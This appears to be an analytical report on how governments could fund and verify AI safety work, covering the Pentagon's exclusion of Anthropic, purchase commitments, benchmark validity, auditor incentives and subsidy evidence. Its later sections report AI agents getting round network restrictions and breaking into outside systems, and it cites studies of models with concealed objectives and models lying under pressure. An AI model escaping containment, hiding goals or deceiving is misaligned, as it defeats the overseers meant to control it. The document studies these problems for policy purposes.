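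In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

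Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He also told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised such concerns.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The next day, one of his under secretaries sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

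Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in its favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The law in the California case allows the Secretary to exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage a military system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit this description. She also found that the law did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Nobody disputed that the department could choose a different supplier.

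The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under this law. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive was irrelevant.

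MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon reasonably feared a defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to penalise an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

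The courts also differed on how far Anthropic's safeguards had obstructed the government. The majority in Washington noted that Claude had failed to do things government users asked. Lin described one such case, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had used the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to correct this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The case is a small example of the safety tax, since a public health agency has good reasons to ask questions about diseases that a safeguard would flag as suspicious.

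In October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, arguing that it leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. While the request is pending, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude from its systems and from the work its contractors do for it.

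A government can thus use its purchasing power to remove restrictions as well as to promote safety. Officials want methods that make a system more reliable, and the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, but they have much less interest in methods that limit what they can do. If the appeals court's reasoning stands, a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks risks exclusion whenever a department wants those tasks done. Developers that plan to sell to the military may then avoid training their models to refuse such tasks.

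The dispute also shows that a government's influence can extend well beyond its own spending. According to Mint, Anthropic's prospectus warns that the government's attitude toward the company could affect its relations with commercial customers and partners. But Lin struck down the broadest attempt to use that influence. Threatening a company's other business could also discourage safety work just as easily as encourage it.

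### Paying for a method before it exists

A purchasing rule works best when suppliers can already meet it. For a method that nobody has developed yet, a government can use an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if it meets a stated standard.

An advance purchase commitment has to be large enough to cover the risk of failure. If a method costs $50 million to develop and has a 25% chance of success, the developer breaks even on average only if success brings in $200 million after the cost of supplying the product, because a quarter of $200 million is $50 million. If the developer spends 60 cents on supply for every dollar of sales, the government must promise to buy $500 million worth.

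Delay and doubts about the government's promise raise the figure further. If the revenue arrives five years after the investment and the developer could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, it needs about $322 million in net revenue. If it also sees a 20% chance that a future government will break the promise, it needs about $400 million. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic about seven months after signing a two-year agreement, so a developer might reasonably assume a higher chance.

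Once the developer has spent its $50 million, it would rather sell at any price above the cost of supply than not sell at all. A government could then save money by breaking its promise and negotiating a lower price, and a developer that expects this will not start. The commitment therefore has to be legally binding, and a government can make it more convincing by putting the money in an independent fund.

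A research grant for the same project would cost $50 million whether or not it succeeded, so the government would spend $200 million on average for each success. On these simple assumptions, the commitment costs the same on average. Its advantage is that it deters developers who know their chances are poor. A team that privately puts its chance at 10% would accept the grant, but it would not spend $50 million of its own money for an expected return of $20 million.

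A commitment can also attract several competitors. Suppose two developers each have an independent 25% chance of success and share the revenue equally if both succeed. Each then expects about 22% of the total, so the commitment has to rise from $200 million to about $229 million. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 25% to 44%.

### The pneumococcal vaccine and carbon removal

The best-known advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help supply the vaccines to poor countries, and the scheme began operating in 2009. The World Bank guaranteed the donors' payments, which made the promise more credible.

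The donors tied the money to how much each company agreed to supply. GSK and Pfizer each initially agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years. This was 15% of the target of 200 million a year, so each qualified for 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The money paid for a bonus of $3.50 per dose on roughly the first 64 million doses, on top of a basic price of no more than $3.50. Each company could therefore earn up to $7 per dose on early doses and $3.50 on later ones, an average of about $4.25 over the 300 million doses.

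The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the scheme had helped immunise more than 150 million children and save an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage of the vaccines in eligible countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

Nobody knows how much of this would have happened anyway. GSK and Pfizer were already at a late stage of developing their vaccines when the donors made their pledge, and an earlier version had been on sale in the United States since 2000. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the fund overpaid large companies that were already earning billions from the vaccine in rich countries. The comparison with rotavirus is at most weak evidence, because the two vaccines had different suppliers and technical problems.

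The more persuasive defence is that the commitment led companies to build more factories to supply poor countries, rather than to invent a vaccine. Software does not need factories, so this benefit hardly applies to AI safety methods. The vaccine scheme is therefore weak evidence that a purchase commitment would produce a new safety method, though it is better evidence that guaranteed payments can help spread one that is nearly ready.

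Frontier, a fund started in 2022 by Stripe, Alphabet and other companies, applied the idea to a less mature technology. Its founders promised to spend $925 million by 2030 on permanently removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. In 2023 Frontier agreed to pay $53 million to Charm Industrial, which turns plant waste into oil and pumps it underground, to remove 112,000 tonnes. That is about $473 per tonne, far above Frontier's long-term goal of less than $100.

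Frontier pays for such contracts only when the company delivers. But it also makes smaller purchases from very young companies and pays them in advance, because they cannot pay their staff now with revenue that will arrive in 2029. A small AI safety company would have the same problem, so a government that wanted bids from such companies would probably have to combine its purchase commitment with research grants.

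### Which safety methods can a contract define?

Frontier can count the tonnes of carbon dioxide removed, and a regulator can test a vaccine in a clinical trial. In AI safety, the buyer has to write a standard today for a method that may arrive in three years, when the models and the attacks on them will be different. Developers will meet a standard that is too loose with something useless, while one that is too detailed may exclude a better method that nobody had thought of.

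Some methods are easier to define than others:

| Safety method | What a contract could specify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software that repairs security flaws | Share of planted flaws repaired without breaking the program | Real flaws may be harder to find |
| Weapons filter | Share of new attacks blocked, with limits on refusals and computing costs | Attackers adapt after delivery |
| Interpretability tool | Share of faults found that examiners have hidden in a model | Natural faults may look different |
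| Training that gives a model safe goals | No agreed test | A model may behave well only when tested |

For a filter, the buyer could hire testers to invent attacks after delivery, so that the developer cannot prepare for them. It could also spread the payments over several years and stop them if the filter fails a later test. Paying this way would make a purchase commitment similar to an adoption subsidy, with the advantage that the price and the standard are fixed in advance.

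Hidden-fault tests, in which researchers plant a fault in a model and others try to find it, partly address the problem of measuring interpretability that the Federation of American Scientists raised. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. A government could pay for tools that pass many such tests, although those tools might still miss faults that nobody planted.

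Methods intended for systems more capable than people are the hardest to define. A buyer may be unable to tell whether such a system is safe or only appears safe, and a large payment gives the developer a reason to make it appear safe even if it is not. Research grants suit this work better because the funder does not have to certify the result.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The closest case so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition that the Pentagon agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The organisers tested the systems on open-source programs of the kind that hospitals, banks and utilities depend on. These systems reduce the damage that someone could do by using AI to break into computers, though they do not make AI models themselves safer.

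The task suited a prize because the organisers could check the results. They had planted flaws in real programs, so they knew where the flaws were. They could then run each repaired program to see whether the flaw was gone and the program still worked. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

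DARPA paid seven small companies up to $1 million each to take part, and gave each of the seven finalists $2 million after the semi-final. The three winners of the final then shared $8.5 million. AI companies also contributed credits for using their models. This mixture of push and pull funding let small teams compete without paying for two years of work from their savings.

A prize usually ends when the winner collects the money, and the winning design may never be used outside the laboratory. To prevent this, DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software. With ARPA-H, a health research agency, it also offered an extra $1.4 million to teams that integrated their systems into software used in critical infrastructure.

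The added sum is about a sixth of what the three winners received, which seems small given that many safety methods fail at this stage. But this method should need less help than most. A company that repairs a flaw for $152 protects its own customers and may avoid a very expensive break-in, so it has a commercial reason to keep using the tool. A weapons filter, by contrast, has a continuing cost that a single integration prize would not cover.

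## Deciding which spending counts as safety

Few safety methods can be tested as cleanly as the repairs in DARPA's competition, but every funding instrument depends on a definition of safety. Officials need one to decide which proposals a grant scheme accepts, which salaries and chips a tax credit covers, and which systems a department may buy. Public money pays for ordinary product development if the definition is loose, while a narrow definition excludes methods that nobody had thought of when officials wrote it.

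A government can base a subsidy on what a developer spends on safety, the practices it adopts, or the results it achieves. For a weapons filter, the government could refund part of the engineers' salaries, pay a fixed sum for each month the filter runs, or pay according to the share of new attacks the filter blocks. Officials can verify spending from a company's accounts, but a developer can spend a lot and achieve nothing. The public wants results, but they are by far the hardest of the three to measure.

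### Relabelled expenses

When a government rewards one kind of spending, companies can relabel other expenses to get the reward. From 2008, for example, companies that China classed as high-tech paid 15% tax on their profits instead of 25%. To qualify, a large company had to spend at least 3% of its sales on research, among other conditions. Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 100 million and research spending of 29 million. One more million of research would bring it to the 3% threshold and save it about 10 million in tax. If it has no useful project for that million, its accountants can look for other expenses to classify as research.

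*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) found that many companies relabelled other spending as research. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses. Companies just above the threshold for the tax cut reported more research but unusually low other administrative expenses, which suggests that they had moved costs from one heading to the other. Relabelling accounted for an estimated 24% or so of reported research. It made the policy more expensive, but the policy still increased genuine research.

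Arbel, who co-wrote the American proposal for a safety credit, responds to this kind of worry by arguing that developers would not risk their reputation for a modest subsidy. He is probably right about outright fraud by the largest companies, since even a $10 million credit is very little to a developer with $50 billion in revenue. An ordinary percentage credit is also less tempting than the Chinese tax cut, because $1 million of false claims earns only $250,000 at a 25% rate.

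But companies can usually relabel AI research as safety work without lying. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably has improved the product and, arguably, its safety, so a company could publicly defend either label. Small developers also have less reputation to lose. And if $10 million is too little to make a large company cheat, it may also be too little to change what the company researches.

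Subsidizing specific safety practices avoids disputes over a developer's accounts, but a developer can adopt a practice in name only. For example, it could set a filter to block only the most blatant harmful requests, which would please customers and still let it report that every conversation passes through a filter. To notice this, an inspector would have to try to get harmful requests past the filter, and would then be measuring results rather than checking that the practice was adopted.

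### Safety tests that measure general ability

A funder that pays for results needs a way to measure them, and the obvious candidates are benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

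They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they calculated the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

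Two tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation is therefore hard to tell apart from one more capability test. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. In these results, a higher score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
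| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
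| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. One of these benchmarks was GPQA, the science test that Huang and colleagues used to measure how much ability a model lost through safety training. Other researchers have used GPQA in experiments on supervising advanced AI, so the same score can count as lost ability in one paper and as progress on safety in another.

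If a government paid developers for higher TruthfulQA scores, a company could collect the money by training a larger model on more data, which it probably planned to do anyway. The jailbreak and weapons tests are harder to exploit this way. A more capable model usually does worse on WMDP, the weapons test, because it knows more, so a developer would have to suppress dangerous knowledge to earn the payment.

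The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of property being measured. Researchers often use the Brier score to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but that score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general knowledge test. Another measure, which leaves out accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20.

These correlations are across different models, so they do not show how a particular method changes one model. Even the Brier score can be useful for comparing two techniques on the same model. A government could therefore pay for the difference a method makes with everything else held constant. Ren and colleagues doubt that such rules last, because researchers have often ignored them. For example, one bias test included a set of questions only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported scores on those questions as evidence of safety. A government is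 better able to enforce its rules than a research community because it can refuse to pay.

### Newer benchmarks and their weaknesses

Researchers have since tried to build tests that separate safety from ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy. A model is accurate if its statements are true, and honest if they match what it believes. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure. Relatively simple methods made them more honest, so paying for better scores on such a test could reward something other than making models larger.

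A test can be unrelated to capability and still be easy to game. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to judge whether 571 records of agents at work are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Its main score combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

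F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, for a score of 0.69. It would beat five of the 21 models tested, although it cannot tell a safe record from an unsafe one.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts an agent as safe if it tries to do something harmful and fails. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest science scores in the group, ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm. It was second worst on a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A government's choice between these tests would change which companies it paid.

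Wang and colleagues also found that relationships between tests can vanish as the sample grows. Among seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm seemed to do badly at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. Their preprint uses a single run of each model, so even the larger sample gives only rough correlations. Still, a payment rule based on a handful of current models could rely on a relationship that disappears when more models are tested.

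Most benchmarks also ignore how often a danger arises and how much harm it does. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. For instance, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. But requests for sexual content are more than 100 times as common, so by this formula the model would answer about 900 of them in every 100,000 conversations, compared with one about self-harm. (The paper gives 120 instead of 900, which does not follow from its figures.) A government would still have to decide how the harm from one kind of answer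 compares with the harm from the other.

### Methods that make models both safer and more useful

Capability spillover is the gain in an AI system's general abilities from work funded as safety work. The best-known source is training on human ratings, which made InstructGPT less prone to inventing facts and more useful, and helped turn language models into a large business.

People who regard training models on human ratings as safety research argue that a powerful system that misunderstands its instructions could do enormous damage. They distinguish how much a system can do from how well people can direct it, and they worry that in unfamiliar situations a system may keep its skills but lose the goals its developers intended. Critics reply that people prefer cleverer assistants, so training a model to please them largely means making it cleverer. Much of what the raters judge is also commercial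 work, such as writing code or summarising documents, and people sometimes prefer things that harm themselves or others.

Ren and colleagues consider arguments of this kind a poor guide and rely on the correlations, so they mostly side with the critics. Their evidence is strong against using preference tests to measure safety but weaker against the training itself because, as they acknowledge, current tests would miss the rare failures that worry its supporters.

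AE Studio wants taxpayers to fund safety methods that also improve the product, because these methods spread without further subsidy. The main objection is that public money may pay for work companies would do anyway, since they already have a commercial reason to develop promising methods. Ren and colleagues add that if a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, researchers should work on the problems that remain.

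A more capable model may also make the race between developers more dangerous. The model by Jensen and colleagues, in which θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, gives a way to weigh the two effects. Suppose a published method multiplies every developer's productivity in safety by a and in performance by b, and developers leave their computing as it was. The odds that each avoids a disaster then change by a factor of

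a·b^(−θ)

If the method raises performance by 50%, it has to make safety work at least 22% more productive to do more good than harm when θ is 0.5, and at least 84% more productive when θ is 1.5. Since nobody knows θ, a funder has good reason to prefer projects with little capability spillover, and to support others only while they are too speculative for companies to fund.

### Government institutes, standards bodies and private verifiers

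Someone also has to check whether a developer meets the definition. A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute does not depend on fees from the developer and may have access to classified information about weapons. But it would need many more staff to examine every subsidised system each year, and its judgement could follow the government's interests. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, was about safeguards that officials regarded as defects.

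Standards bodies write rules that any qualified auditor can apply. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, covers how a company organises its work with AI, so a company could be certified and still release a dangerous model. Committees also tend to take years to agree on a standard.

Private verifiers could move faster than governments. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman point out that governments adapt slowly and that most of the people who understand AI best work for the companies that build and sell it. They want a partnership between government and the private sector, because some tasks belong to government alone. Under an earlier proposal by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, private regulators would compete to sell their services to the companies they regulate.

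Competition might make verifiers cheaper and more inventive, but it might also make them lenient. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests that insurance could discourage safetywashing. An insurer that believes a developer's exaggerated claims will charge too little and lose money when something goes wrong. Insurance works best for ordinary accidents, since no insurer could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

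### New laws in California and Illinois

California enacted two laws on private AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organizations". By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for joining this category and procedures for suspending organizations that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

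The law does not require developers to hire a verifier, and the state does not endorse the systems that verifiers assess. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant but does not settle the case. Under an early draft, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would instead have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

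A later draft of California's law had a minimum standard for compliance with the law and an advanced one for systems that substantially exceeded it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A government could have subsidized only the systems that met the advanced standard, and so wasted less money on work the law already required. The final law has neither standard, so a government that wanted to use California's verifiers would have to set its own.

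The companion law, AB 1405, covers audits that check compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or carry out these audits. Auditors must give the company a signed report and must not punish employees who report wrongdoing. The agency can deregister auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

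Illinois went further and made audits compulsory through SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or, for companies that qualify later, 90 days after they first qualify.

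Illinois auditors will mainly examine practices. According to LegiScan's summary of the law, *IL SB0315* (2026), each large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks its compliance. Because the developer writes the plan, a cautious company that promises a lot can fail an audit that a competitor passes by promising less. A subsidy for passing would give developers a reason to promise less.

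None of the three laws pays anyone to be safer, though they may help create the auditors that a subsidy would need. More laws may follow. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told officials to study a similar system, and that under a draft bill in Congress, the federal government would license the verifiers and require large developers to hire them.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

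In both states, a developer can choose and pay its own auditor. SB 813 forbids any payment that depends on the verdict, but the auditor still hopes to be hired again. If it charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a client for ten years, an honest failing grade in the first year could cost it $9 million. A subsidy would make the problem worse, because a failing grade would then cost the developer money too.

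The auditor's employees may also hope for a job with the client. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much these incentives matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories that had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

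A government that pays for safety could copy this arrangement by choosing the auditor itself and deducting the fee from the subsidy. Repeating some of the tests would be harder than in Gujarat, since few people are qualified to attack a weapons filter. But without honest auditors, a certified subsidy loses its advantage in Jensen's model over one that developers can spend as they like.

### Standards that go out of date

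Safety tests can stop measuring what they were designed to measure. Researchers built ANLI, a language test, from examples that fooled the best models of the time. It may once have captured a distinct weakness, but Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between ANLI scores and general capability. A subsidy for good ANLI scores today would mostly reward developers for having modern models.

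A standard that describes a method in detail goes out of date even faster. A government that defined an approved weapons filter in early 2025 by copying Anthropic's first one would have required separate checks on the question and the answer. A developer that switched to Anthropic's much cheaper later design, which dropped the separate checks, would have lost its subsidy. A government can avoid this by defining the filter by the share of attacks it stops, provided that the attacks are new. Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues, 170 tested only for known dangers with fixed questions, and just two looked for entirely unforeseen dangers.

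SB 813 requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as the technology changes. However, developers are less likely to invest in a safety method if the standard may change before they receive the first payment. A government could reduce that risk by announcing the payment rate and revision dates several years ahead.

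## How much incentives change what is deployed

With a clear definition of safety and an honest auditor, a government can be confident that it is paying for a real safeguard. It still needs to know whether the developer would have deployed that safeguard without the money, which nobody can observe directly.

Suppose a government pays $100 to each of 100 companies that adopt a safety method, and 60 of them would have adopted it anyway. The programme costs $10,000 and produces 40 extra adopters, so each extra adopter costs $250. If 90 would have adopted it anyway, each extra adopter costs $1,000.

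The subsidy may also have led some of the 40 companies to adopt the method sooner than they otherwise would have. If all 40 would have adopted it two years later without the subsidy, the $10,000 buys 80 company-years of use at $125 each, and nothing after that. This could still be worth the money if a catastrophe is most likely in those two years, but an evaluator who checks only in the first year would think the gain was permanent.

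### Hospitals, air conditioners and lifting equipment

In 2009 the US Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered hospitals and doctors money to replace paper files with electronic health records. Ordinary acute care hospitals qualified, while others, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, did not. In *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2017), Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used the excluded hospitals to estimate what would have happened without the payments. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) gives the share of hospitals that adopted electronic records each year:

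| | Before the payments | After the payments began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2% | 14.2% | +11.0 points |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1% | 3.3% | +3.2 points |

The annual adoption rate rose by 3.2 percentage points even in hospitals that received no payments. If the eligible hospitals would have sped up by the same amount without the payments, 6.4% of them would have adopted electronic records each year. The incentives then account for the remaining 7.8 points of their annual rate, or about 55% of adoption under the programme.

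HealthExec's *HITECH ACT boosted EHR adoption in hospitals* reports more than 4,200 eligible hospitals, and Relias Media's *HITECH Incentives Made a Difference in Hospital EHR Adoption* reports about $21 billion in incentives for them. An extra 7.8 percentage points a year over five years comes to 39% of the hospitals, or roughly 1,600 extra adopters. On this rough calculation, the government spent $5 million per eligible hospital, or about $13 million per extra adopter.

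The comparison has two weaknesses. By 2009 the excluded hospitals had hardly begun to adopt electronic records, while the eligible ones were further along and might have sped up more even without the payments. Congress also arranged for Medicare, the public insurer for older people, to pay less from 2015 to hospitals that did not use electronic records, so the estimate reflects the approaching penalty as well as the incentive payments.

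Mexican households responded much less to a subsidy. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2014), in *Cash for Coolers*, studied a programme that helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners between 2009 and 2012. The size of the subsidy depended on a household's past electricity use. Boomhower and Davis (2014), in *A credible approach for measuring inframarginal participation in energy efficiency programs*, compared households just above and below the usage cut-offs. These households are nearly identical apart from the subsidy they were offered, so the subsidy probably explains any difference in participation.

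In the working-paper version, Boomhower and Davis report that raising the air-conditioner subsidy from $110 to $170 increased participation by only 21%. If 100 households take part at $110, the government pays $11,000. At $170, it pays 121 households a total of $20,570. The 21 extra households therefore cost $9,570, or about $456 each, because the other 100 also receive the higher amount.

Boomhower and Davis estimate that free riders, who took the money for something they would have done anyway, reduced the programme's cost-effectiveness by about 50%, as one would expect if half the participants had needed no subsidy. This estimate requires stronger assumptions than the 21% does, because researchers cannot tell directly from participants' records what those households would have bought without the programme.

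Ohio's state insurer for workplace injuries pays part of the cost when employers buy safety equipment, such as machines that lift heavy loads. Wurzelbacher and colleagues (2014) compared injury claims at employers that received these grants before and after the equipment arrived, and found that claims fell substantially. This comparison helps to show whether the equipment prevents injuries, which is a different question from the one the Mexican study addresses. It cannot show how many employers would have bought the equipment with their own money, because every employer in it had received a grant.

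A before-and-after comparison can also exaggerate the benefit of the equipment. Suppose a warehouse normally has four injuries a year, has eight in an unlucky year and then applies for a grant. If it has four the next year, injuries have halved, but they probably would have without the grant. An AI developer might likewise seek help after an unusually high number of incidents.

Inspectors can see equipment, and it works without much persuasion. However, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, concluded that programmes aimed at workers' attitudes and behaviour have little or no effect on reported injuries. Paying AI developers to hold safety training for their staff might therefore change very little, even if every developer held it.

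### Having a safeguard and using it well

To receive HITECH payments, hospitals had to show "meaningful use" of their electronic records, for example by entering a minimum share of prescriptions electronically; buying the software was not enough. Yet when the results appeared, Jha wrote on Twitter that using the records to improve care would be the hard part, as Fierce Healthcare reported. In a University of Michigan press release reprinted by Medical Xpress (2017), Adler-Milstein said that the money might not feel well spent yet, given the many problems with the records, but that she expected it would in ten years.

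The number of appliances replaced was a poor measure of the Mexican programme's results. Davis and colleagues found that a new refrigerator cut a household's electricity use by about 8%, roughly a quarter of what planners had predicted. Households that replaced an air conditioner used more electricity than before, probably because the new machines were cheaper to run and so people ran them more.

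Coverage is a similar problem for AI safeguards. Anthropic released its first models with a filter against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filter did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026. A government that paid Anthropic a flat sum for having the filter would have paid in full during those eleven months. If the government had instead paid for each conversation the filter checked, Anthropic would have received nothing for the 133 million unchecked conversations and would have had a financial reason to notice them sooner.

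A safeguard can also cover the right activity and still fail when someone has to act on it. Under a rule OpenAI described in August 2026, staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious monitoring alerts is a false alarm. On 20 September, one of its agents got round network restrictions during a training run. The automatic shut-off did not work, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after receiving the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. It is unclear whether the rule applied to that alert, but a company that checked only whether monitoring was in place would have recorded no problem.

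### Public programmes and AI safeguards

Researchers cannot yet repeat Adler-Milstein and Jha's comparison for AI because governments have hardly begun to pay developers for adopting safeguards, so there is no subsidised group to compare with an unsubsidised one. The evidence that payments would lead developers to use AI safeguards comes from economic models and other industries.

Government testers have had some influence on safeguards. Anthropic has let the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, look for weaknesses in its systems. The company says their work "materially improved the security of our systems". This is a subsidy in kind, since skilled attackers are scarce and the governments charged nothing. But Anthropic also invites outsiders to attack its filters at its own expense, so it might have found the same weaknesses later without the governments' help.

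Public tools and contracts have also affected what organisations do. In one small case, METR switched from a private testing tool to Inspect, the British government's free one. In a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon, a large customer, pressed the company to remove restrictions. Neither case shows a government payment leading a developer to deploy a safeguard.

### What came before the changes of 2025 and 2026

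Developers did change their safeguards a good deal in 2025 and 2026 without subsidies. The order of events suggests what moved them, but an event can come just before a change without causing it:

| Change | What had recently happened | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic turns on stronger weapons safeguards (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4 was ready for release | Its own safety policy |
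| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers to security and related work (from April 2026) | Its models had become much better at hacking | Its exposure was growing faster than its defences |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (summer 2026) | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and tests suggested that Astra might be highly dangerous | Both events |
| Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations and some training (summer 2026) | OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and Anthropic then found three of its own | Weak containment and monitoring |
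| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September 2026) | An agent got round network restrictions | A gap in its controls |
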